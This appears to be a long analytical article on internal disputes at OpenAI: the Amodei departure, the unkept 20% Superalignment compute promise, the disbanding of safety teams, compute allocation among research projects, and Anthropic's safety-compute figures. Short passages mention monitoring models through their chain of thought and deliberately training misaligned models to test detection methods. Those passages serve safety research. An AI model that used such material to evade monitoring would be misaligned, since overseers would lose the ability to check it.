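Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused its leaders of betraying the founding mission, produced some sworn evidence about why Amodei left. That question was a side issue in the case, and the jury's verdict for Altman, reported in KTVU's *Live updates*, did not settle it. The most direct evidence is in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025. Lawyers asked Sutskever about a memo he wrote in 2023 to persuade OpenAI's independent directors to remove Altman. In it he wrote that Amodei wanted to run all research at OpenAI and have Brockman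 fired, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those conditions. Sutskever testified that the conditions seemed unfair to him and that Altman should have refused them outright.

Hagey and Jin report different terms for late 2020, when Amodei told Altman that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. The two accounts may describe different moments, or they may describe the same demand, since an executive who won't work with a colleague is asking the company to choose between them.

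Sutskever was not a neutral witness, because he was a party to this episode. His memo put it under the heading "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". He admitted that he did not know exactly what Amodei's conditions were, and he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. His source for another entry in the memo, about Altman setting Daniela Amodei against the executive Mira Murati, was Murati herself.

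### Safety, commerce, trust or control

Hao writes that Amodei and Anthropic's other founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman about how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. The dispute was mostly about what to do after GPT-3 was trained, including when to release it and what to promise Microsoft. They agreed that OpenAI should train the model, which Amodei had championed.

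The Microsoft deal is the best-documented case of a dispute about safety policy. According to Amodei's notes, as described in Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, he had argued for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, which committed the lab to stop competing with and help any rival that came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely. Protecting that clause was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. An unsigned summary of the same investigation, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, adds that Microsoft obtained the power to block mergers, which would have made the clause nearly worthless, and that Altman denied this until Amodei read the provision aloud. The notes give only one side, but if the account is accurate, the dispute was by then also about honesty.

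There is also good evidence that they disagreed over commerce. In his final weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies, which try to do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers of AI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. He therefore accepted some commerce when he left, and Anthropic's later revenue does not by itself show that he was insincere. It does suggest that a lab building frontier models will find it hard to limit commercial work to a quarter, because someone has to pay for the compute. Hao argues that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI more in style than in substance, though one Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has called her an unreliable source on the company.

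People with little else in common complained about Altman's honesty. Sutskever was on the other side from Amodei in 2020, yet three years later he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence was second-hand, and he said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. But he also testified from his own experience that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run. At the trial, the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were among the witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Their testimony concerned Altman's removal in 2023, so it supports Amodei's complaint only indirectly. Altman denied being dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Fortune, 2026).

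The remaining explanation is control, and Hao thinks the split was partly about power. The two terms Amodei reportedly set for staying support her, because they concerned authority rather than chips or release policy. But a request for a direct line to the board could come from ambition or from an executive who cares only about safety and no longer believes his boss's promises. Amodei's long campaign to keep Brockman off the language project is easier to explain by personal distrust than by a theory of AI safety.

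No single one of these explains the split, and the order of events suggests how they combined.

The distrust began with the layoffs and conflicting promises of 2017 and 2018. Amodei's group later felt misled about two major decisions, the Microsoft deal and the sale of GPT-3. No account attributes their departure to OpenAI refusing them compute, whereas the researchers who left Google did so after losing chips. Belief in scaling doesn't distinguish the two sides either, since Radford, who stayed, believed in language models as much as anyone.

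### What a shared mission could have prevented

OpenAI's executives shared a mission, and the lab tied pay to its charter, but they still competed for status and quarreled over credit, including who met a former president. A shared mission should have prevented these quarrels more easily than any others, because someone who cares only about whether AI goes well has no reason to mind who gets the credit. Perhaps the mission had not displaced ordinary ambition, or perhaps the executives saw public standing as a way to influence what OpenAI did.

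The mission also could not settle how much to sell or when to release a model, because both sides could appeal to it. Altman's supporters could argue that OpenAI needed revenue to reach its goal, and Amodei's group could reply that pursuing revenue would ruin that goal. Hao told Big Think much the same about the 2023 crisis, when OpenAI's leaders again disagreed about how to reach a founding goal that nobody disputed.

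The mission probably made the breakdown of trust worse because, in terms of the lobbying model, it raised the value of the prize. According to Hao, Amodei saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as immoral behaviour that could endanger humanity, whereas employees of an ordinary company might have seen it as office politics.

More specific agreements might have helped. OpenAI had Amodei and Sutskever set the direction of research together, although Amodei had said he would stay only if Sutskever was not in charge. A clear decision about who ran research would have disappointed somebody in 2018, but it might have spared the lab two years of argument. If the board had checked the Microsoft contract against the charter before anyone signed it, the executives would not have had to rely on Altman's description of the contract. After the split, Altman put Murati in charge of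 research, product and partnerships, with safety as a key part of her job. This gave one person authority over work that the factions had fought about, but it also removed some of the distance between safety research and sales.

Anthropic's founders were able to leave OpenAI because others would fund them, and the wider safety movement, which shared their goal, made leaving easier. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who were both worried about AI risk, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Tallinn has since said that the founders could have raised the money elsewhere but did not want investors' desire for profit to play a large part at the start.

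In November 2023, just after removing Altman, OpenAI's board held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. When a lawyer later asked him why, he said, "I just didn't want to." He testified that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended almost at once.

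## OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute for alignment

Sutskever stayed at OpenAI when Amodei's group left. In July 2023 he and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, announced a new team, Superalignment, that would try to learn within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they promised that over four years the problem would get 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date".

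The team wanted to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. Before trusting it, the team would have to train it on tasks too hard for people to judge, search it automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that the tests caught them.

The promise also helped OpenAI keep people. Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool" in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. When OpenAI announced the promise, Leike posted that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

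### What the promise left open

The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, which may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received. Many people took it to mean a fifth of all the compute the company would ever have. Even the law professor Peter Salib, in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), described it simply as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources.

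OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the compute over the four years. A person familiar with the team told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that OpenAI had never set clear metrics. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team did not know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The amount of compute promised depends heavily on how the promise is read. Suppose OpenAI had C chip-hours a year when it made the promise, and its capacity then tripled every year. It would have C in the first year, 3C in the second, 9C in the third and 27C in the fourth. The percentages below are shares of each year's capacity.

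| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of C each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2C |
| 1% of C for three years, then 17% of C | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2C |
| 20% of C each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8C |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8C |

The last reading gives safety research 40 times as much compute as the first. OpenAI could keep its promise under the first reading even if safety's share of its compute fell to 0.2%. The researchers would have the same number of chip-hours every year, while the models they needed to study kept getting bigger.

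A company that expects to grow can keep a promise of this kind with a small share of its later compute. In this example, OpenAI could give the team nothing for three years and then deliver the entire 0.2C in the fourth, using about 0.7% of that year's compute. The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can prove before then that OpenAI has broken the narrowest version of its promise.

### What the team received

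Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. The team received a much smaller amount in the company's regular compute budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but the sources said that executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

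The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a machine smarter than themselves. One source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, instead of the promised 20%. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. If the 1% to 2% is a count of chip-hours, it overstates the team's share of computing power. For example, if an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, 2% of the chip-hours provides only about 0.7% of the computing power. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

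The reported share looks low even if the promise meant 5% of C a year. If capacity was tripling annually, it would have averaged about 1.6C over the ten months the team existed, so 5% of C would have been about 3% of the company's compute on average and 2% by the end. The reported figures fit well only if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. The two investigations may have relied on some of the same sources, and researchers who lost an argument over compute are not neutral. But Leike, who had led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

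According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. She may have been right about the scale. Kahn put the team at about 25 people when it closed, so a billion dollars over four years would have given each of them about $10 million of compute a year, which they might have struggled to spend well at first. The team would also have used compute most heavily late in the plan, once the automated researcher existed. A slow start would therefore have been reasonable, but that doesn't explain why executives refused extra chips for experiments the team was ready to run.

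Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman and staff forced the board to reinstate him. Sutskever never returned to work, and the sources said this left the team without the only member influential enough to win it compute. A sixth person said the shortage had affected the team from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if the team was always short of compute and Sutskever's absence made the shortage worse.

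A reserved share is supposed to make this kind of lobbying unnecessary by making the split obvious, but OpenAI's promise did not set an amount for any particular quarter. Superalignment had to ask for chips like every other team, and it had a new grievance because its members thought the company already owed them the compute.

### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike followed with a two-word post, "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). Three days later Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and had reached a breaking point. He complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

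Leike wanted more than compute for his own team. According to The Blaze, he also wanted OpenAI to put more effort into security, monitoring, confidentiality and the effects of AI on society, among other things. Much of that effort would have gone to other teams, so it is hard to explain his complaint as a manager defending his budget.

Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was safe and beneficial. His praise is weaker evidence than Leike's criticism, because OpenAI at the time required departing employees to sign an agreement that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about that provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork, but anyone leaving that week still had a financial reason to avoid criticising it.

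OpenAI then told the remaining Superalignment staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company described this as a deeper integration with its research teams that had begun weeks earlier. Altman conceded that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do".

A longer reply from Altman and Brockman shows that the two sides also disagreed about research. Altman and Brockman wanted tight feedback loops and rigorous testing, and Kahn understood them to favour testing models in development over working out in theory how to make future models safe. Leike's team existed because its founders thought existing methods would fail on machines smarter than people. Both sides said they wanted safe AI, but an executive who expects to learn most from testing the next model will think a chip-hour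 does less good when used for Superalignment than elsewhere, and will see little harm in refusing the team's request for it.

Salib rejected this kind of defence. He argued that even if views inside OpenAI had honestly changed, a company that had called a danger existential ten months earlier should not dissolve the team working on it, especially when its chief scientist was still worried. He concluded that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or the people who left were deluded. This leaves out the possibility that OpenAI's leaders still took the danger seriously but preferred to address it differently. That explanation would be easier to believe if they had said what share of compute their own approach would get.

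### A promise to the whole company

In July 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI still planned to honour its 20% compute promise and what steps it would take. They also asked what percentage of its compute safety research was getting, if OpenAI did not plan to keep the promise (US Senate, 2024).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV. He added "as we said last july", but OpenAI's statement in July 2023 was different.

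The original announcement partly supports him. OpenAI promised the compute for work on a problem rather than to a named team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Salib and others therefore went slightly beyond the text when they wrote that OpenAI had promised the compute to the team.

But OpenAI made the promise specifically for aligning superintelligence. The same announcement said the new team's work would be in addition to existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and bias. Altman's wording, "safety efforts", means all of that could count towards the 20%. A company that already spent 15% of its compute on making its chatbot follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests could keep such a promise by adding another 5%, even if it spent nothing on aligning superintelligence.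 Mowshowitz accuses OpenAI of trying to make people forget both the original promise and how badly it broke it.

Altman's version also dropped the words "secured to date". Taken literally, that makes the promise much bigger, because a fifth of all OpenAI's current compute is far more than a fifth of what it had in 2023. He probably didn't mean to enlarge the promise, and the change suggests instead that OpenAI's leaders were not working from a precise definition.

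### What happened to the safety staff

Several of Leike's colleagues left over the following months, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". He also said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so closing Superalignment did not end all of its research.

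Meanwhile, the company grew from 770 employees when the board removed Altman to about 1,700 a year later, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Combined with Kokotajlo's estimate, those figures suggest that AGI safety staff fell from about 4% of the company to about 1%. The comparison is rough because his count leaves out people who worked on the safety of current models. It also depends on whom he counted, since Kahn's figure of 25 people on Superalignment in May leaves very few of the people in Kokotajlo's count for all other AGI safety work.

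In October 2024 OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its departing leader, Miles Brundage, said the company would distribute the staff among other teams (Fortune, 2024). According to the same article, Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side.

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in Musk's lawsuit about the team's closure. She said staff could look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but she left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. She thought the company would struggle to achieve its mission without that work, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). On cross-examination, she was asked whether she understood how much compute AI development needed, such as the compute OpenAI got through its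 Microsoft deals. Altman and Amodei had earlier had the same dispute over what the mission required.

OpenAI also had a Mission Alignment team, whose job was to promote the company's mission. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it, on the same day that Murati said she was leaving. In 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team and transferred its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's chief futurist but had left by August, as had Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

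The largest change came in July 2026, when OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose job had until then covered only research. The Next Web reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left during the reorganisation. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain.

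The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle catastrophic model risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but they disagree about whether this means the team no longer exists. In early August OpenAI slowed work on a model after finding that its hacking abilities had reached what the company considered a critical level, so it still had at least some ability to act on a warning. But spreading the work across several teams makes it harder for outsiders to tell how many people and chips are assigned to it.

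### What would have made the promise enforceable

OpenAI could have removed most of the ambiguity on its own. It could have stated C in chip-hours, adjusted for the power of each type of chip, and set a minimum for every quarter. It could also have written a short list of qualifying research, so that ordinary product work didn't count towards the total. Leike could then have shown Murati a missed target, and she would have had to defend breaking a rule instead of telling him the promise was unrealistic.

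Control of the machines might have mattered more than the wording of the promise. Superalignment had to request chips, so executives could break the promise by refusing. If the team had held a fixed block of machines, executives would have had to take machines away, which is more visible and harder to justify than refusing a request. The team could have lent out idle machines on condition that it could call them back. But OpenAI had many urgent training runs and customers in 2023, and it could not have moved those chips to them quickly.

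Someone outside management also needed to check the numbers. The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI was the natural choice because its duty was to the mission. But the board lost its fight with Altman less than five months after the promise, and the directors most concerned about safety left. A change of directors would have been less likely to disrupt the work of an outside auditor with a fixed term and a right to publish.

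OpenAI could have attached a penalty to its promise, such as delaying its next large training run until it had made up any shortfall in safety compute. The people planning that run would then have had a reason to help Superalignment get its chips. But they would also have had a reason to relabel their own work as safety research, so the auditor would have needed the final say on what counted.

Suing OpenAI was less likely to work. A researcher who had turned down another job because of the promise would have had to show that it was definite enough to rely on and that breaking it had caused a measurable loss. Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding mission failed in May 2026, when the judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, KTVU reported. His case was not about the 20%, so it does not settle whether anyone could have enforced that promise.

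OpenAI's expected stock market listing could give a future promise more legal force. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, so breaking a promise to spend a set percentage of its compute on safety would be riskier if OpenAI had made it in a prospectus rather than a blog post. For the same reason, the company's lawyers would probably advise it not to state a percentage.

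## How OpenAI divides compute among research projects and products

Every research team at OpenAI has to request compute, and executives turned down Superalignment's requests. By late 2025, chief research officer Mark Chen and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever, were in charge of dividing compute among research projects.

In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen said that every one to two months he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them all. They then allocate chips according to the ranking, partly to show the company's roughly 500 researchers what its priorities are. Chen said the hardest part was telling people that OpenAI couldn't fund their project for now.

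If Chen and Pachocki spent fifteen minutes on each project, one round of reviews would take 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks. They presumably have to rely on summaries, often from the people requesting the chips.

Chen said in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) that OpenAI's research leaders had become "a little bit more directive" by June 2026. He named three main research areas. Pre-training gives models broad knowledge, reinforcement learning teaches them to reason, and the third area combines alignment with post-training, the work that shapes a model's behaviour before release. Each research organisation contributes three to five bets to the main roadmap, and those bets get large blocks of compute. Managers also receive flexible pools of compute to use on projects they believe in, and the research leaders can adjust the allocations.

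If each area is one organisation, the two executives now have to choose only nine to fifteen big bets. To be one of them, an alignment project may have to compete with work that makes the next model more useful to customers.

In a spring 2026 interview, published by The Transcript Desk as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki explained why OpenAI reserves large blocks of compute for the methods it expects to improve most with scale. He admitted that this is not always the most efficient use of the chips, because they could always speed up many smaller projects a little. But he said a lab that keeps doing that spreads itself too thin to do what matters most. OpenAI has therefore set a minimum amount of compute for scaling, much as it once promised one for alignment. Unlike with the alignment promise, the people who set the scaling minimum also control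 the chips.

Products are supposed to follow from the research. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of product, said Pachocki and Chen set the long-run direction, and that after months of work a researcher messages her to ask how she will use the result. In practice, the choice of research also determines which products survive. OpenAI gave up video generation in 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview transcribed by Versolexis that the Sora video models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, and that it was very hard for OpenAI to pursue both. Research on Sora continued, but for robotics.

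### Where the compute went in 2024

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending is the most detailed, but it is already old because it relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training models, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the cost of research compute over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, so it doubled that figure to $2 billion and added the training cost to get about $5 billion for research and development.

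It estimated the cost of the final training runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges multiply to about $130 million, and the high ends to about $1.2 billion. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs for all the models OpenAI released accounted for 9.6% of its research and development compute, or roughly $480 million.

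By these figures, final training runs accounted for about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and inference for about 26%. The other two-thirds went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The split is uncertain even for 2024. If research compute cost $1 billion that year instead of $2 billion, inference's share rises to 31%. The documents included projections for the last few months of the year and presumably left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than a final training run does, so they probably accounted for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

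No comparable split for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. In March 2026, Denain and Wu were still using the 2024 figures and hoped that OpenAI's stock market listing would provide better ones. Until then, only general statements from executives are available. Chen told Core Memory that exploration gets more compute than training the finished model does. The 2024 figures support his claim, but "exploration" covers both small changes to the next language model and attempts to build a different kind of AI. OpenAI's researchers would soon quarrel over the balance between the two.

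### The complaints of early 2026

Chen also said in that interview that a lab should not respond to rivals with small updates that put it ahead for a few weeks. The same month, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks, Altman declared his "code red" to improve ChatGPT.

Two months later, ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. According to the report, republished as The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". Unlike at Google Brain, executives could refuse these requests, and in the months before the report they often refused people who did not work on language models or gave them too little to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and the image generator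 DALL-E felt neglected. One former senior employee recalled feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

Giving a project too little compute can be worse than giving it none. For example, if a lab has 100 units of compute and ten projects that each need 20 units to get a clear result, it can fully supply five projects and get five clear results. If it instead gives each project 10 units, it uses all its compute and gets no clear results. Executives may then mistake the inconclusive results for failures when they next rank the projects.

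Chen rejected the employees' account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that hundreds of "bottom-up projects" were exploring questions beyond any one product.

Both sides could be right. For example, ten large bets on language models might get 60% of the company's compute, while the other 290 research projects share 10%, or about 0.03% each. Research would still get most of the compute (70%), and hundreds of projects would get some, but nearly everyone outside the large bets would have reason to complain. Chen could settle much of the argument by publishing the share of compute that goes to work other than language models.

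Pachocki gave a better argument for concentrating on the current models in an interview that The Transcript Desk published. He said that research managers normally try not to focus too much on a model's immediate quality, but that OpenAI's models now do so much of the research that their quality helps determine its pace. An improvement to this year's model can therefore speed up long-term projects too. The argument's weakness is that a lab could use it every quarter to postpone any work that doesn't improve the next language model.

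The Financial Times linked three departures to the change of strategy, but the three employees had different grievances. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, left for Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" job of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Only her case was mainly about safety. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, was in a dispute over which route to more capable AI should get the chips.

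### Tworek, Pachocki and continual learning

Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, announced his departure on 5 January 2026 after about seven years at the company. He wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, leading to a stand-off with Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing language-model architecture was more promising. OpenAI sided with Pachocki, according to the headline of a Wired report in Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*.

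A few months later, an interviewer asked Pachocki about the people who had left OpenAI to pursue continual learning. He said the movement confused him a little, because continual learning was exactly what OpenAI was working towards. Its models can already learn from examples and instructions in a prompt, and he said scaling up pre-training and reinforcement learning had done the most so far to improve this ability. Those who left doubt that reinforcement learning will be enough to achieve continual learning, or think it will be very inefficient.

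Tworek and Pachocki shared OpenAI's mission, and both also wanted an AI that keeps learning and had backed reasoning models. They disagreed about what would work, which a commitment to benefit all of humanity doesn't settle. In the earlier model of two teams competing for compute, this is the case where the teams share a goal but each values the other's agenda much less than its own.

The Financial Times describes only a disagreement about the science, though both sides could have made safety arguments. Supporters of the existing approach could have argued that a new architecture might make models harder to monitor. Pachocki thinks one of the most useful ways to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which is in English by default. A new architecture might lose that advantage. They could also have argued that a model that kept learning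 after its release might drift away from the version the lab had tested. Tworek's side could have replied that rivals would build continual learners anyway, and that OpenAI should study their dangers first.

OpenAI has backed unpopular ideas before. Chen told Latent Space that when the company began investing in reasoning, colleagues asked why it should do something new when it had "a machine that works". He credited Pachocki and Sutskever, among others, with the conviction to go ahead, and said it still took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the idea. An internal vote might have rejected it. Central control can therefore protect an unpopular idea from the majority, but only if the people in control believe in it, as Pachocki did with reasoning but not with Tworek's approach to continual learning.

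After leaving, Tworek blamed the lack of risky research at AI companies on the competition to have the best model and on organisation charts that make it hard for teams to work together, according to The Decoder. He also thought pay had become so high that researchers avoided risky projects for fear of losing their jobs. He had just lost an argument over resources, so he had reason to blame the system. But if he is right about pay, some people work on the main bets because it is safer for their careers, and executives will overestimate how many of their staff agree with the strategy.

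Whether OpenAI was right to refuse him depends partly on how soon AI can do research by itself. Chen thought in June 2026 that probably few new bets remained to be made before then. If he was right, OpenAI loses little by refusing an unusual project, because automated researchers can try it later. Otherwise, OpenAI will have dropped its alternatives just when it needed them. Chen said that he and his colleagues like to be proved wrong, and that individual researchers' ideas have become core parts of the roadmap after someone produced hard evidence. But researchers often need compute to produce that evidence.

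### Two people to persuade

Central ranking should reduce lobbying in some ways. Chen and Pachocki are researchers, so they are harder to mislead with an exaggerated result than a finance chief would be. A team that knows it ranks 200th can stop asking for compute and work on something else. Because Pachocki reserves a large block for the most scalable methods, teams have less to gain by fighting over that block each month.

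Ranking projects clearly hasn't ended lobbying at OpenAI. When the interviewer suggested that people do everything in their power to get chips out of him, Chen agreed and said they were "very creative" in trying to make backroom deals. This is good evidence because the remark doesn't flatter his company, though he didn't say how much time people spent lobbying. The schedule probably encourages it. OpenAI makes a new ranking every one to two months, so a team that loses has little reason to stop campaigning. OpenAI could rank projects once a year instead, but it would then take much longer to correct its mistakes.

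A bigger problem is that Pachocki judges the competing research agendas while strongly favouring one of them. Researchers who disagree with him have to persuade him, and if they fail, they can appeal only to Chen, who ranks the projects with him, or to Altman. Others will anticipate this and propose work he is likely to approve. Lobbying would then be less visible to outsiders, but OpenAI would also be testing fewer ideas. One person familiar with its research told the Financial Times that things become "increasingly political" for anyone outside the central teams, which suggests that those with the least compute lobby the most.

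The changes Chen described in June 2026 probably reduce competition for compute in some ways and increase it in others. Flexible pools let researchers take small requests to a manager who knows their work, and no single pool is worth prolonged lobbying. But a place among the three to five bets is worth far more than a slightly higher rank in a spreadsheet of 300 projects, so teams close to the cut-off have more reason to compete for one. The pools will help most if managers use them to give unpopular ideas enough compute for a fair test, and if some of those ideas later win a place on the main roadmap.

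## Anthropic's published figures on its research compute

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Outsiders have had to piece together OpenAI's allocations from leaked documents and interviews.

The estimate appeared on 17 September in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company also measured how much of its AI research was done by AI and how well people can oversee AI agents. Days earlier, Amodei had called on the leading labs to coordinate on deliberately slowing frontier development. Compute was a natural thing to measure because outsiders could check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the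 speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Compute may still be a poor measure of how much safety work gets done.

### What the figures count

The 6% is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Anthropic also defined safety research narrowly, leaving out any work that makes models both safer and more capable, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic did not count the separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous use. For these reasons the company calls the estimate conservative.

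Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of research and development compute. IT之家 reports that 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research went to safety. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of AI-driven research compute was twice its 6% share of all research compute. AI-driven research also can't have used more than half of all research compute, because its safety work alone would then have exceeded that 6%. EconoTimes' version fits better with Anthropic's discussion of limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, because a lab has to know how much the agents already use to set such a limit.

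Anthropic also measured AI's role in its work by task instead of by chips. It sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Its AI model, Claude, then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The main weakness of this method is that Claude rated its own role. The 26% is compatible with either version of the 12%, since a single training run can use more chips than thousands of small tasks.

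AI agents may intensify the competition for compute. Human researchers can set up only so many experiments in a week, which limits how many chips they can use. Agents that design and run experiments overnight remove much of that limit, so a lab could have far more experiments ready, including safety experiments, than its chips can run.

Anthropic describes its metrics as prototypes, and one week is a short sample. Labs do a lot of safety testing just before a release. If safety used 4% of research compute for three weeks and 12% in the week before a launch, the four-week average would be 6%, but a single week's figure would be either 4% or 12%. The share can also fall without safety teams losing any compute, for example when a big training run starts on chips that were idle. Monthly averages published over a year would be much harder to misread.

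### A share of what?

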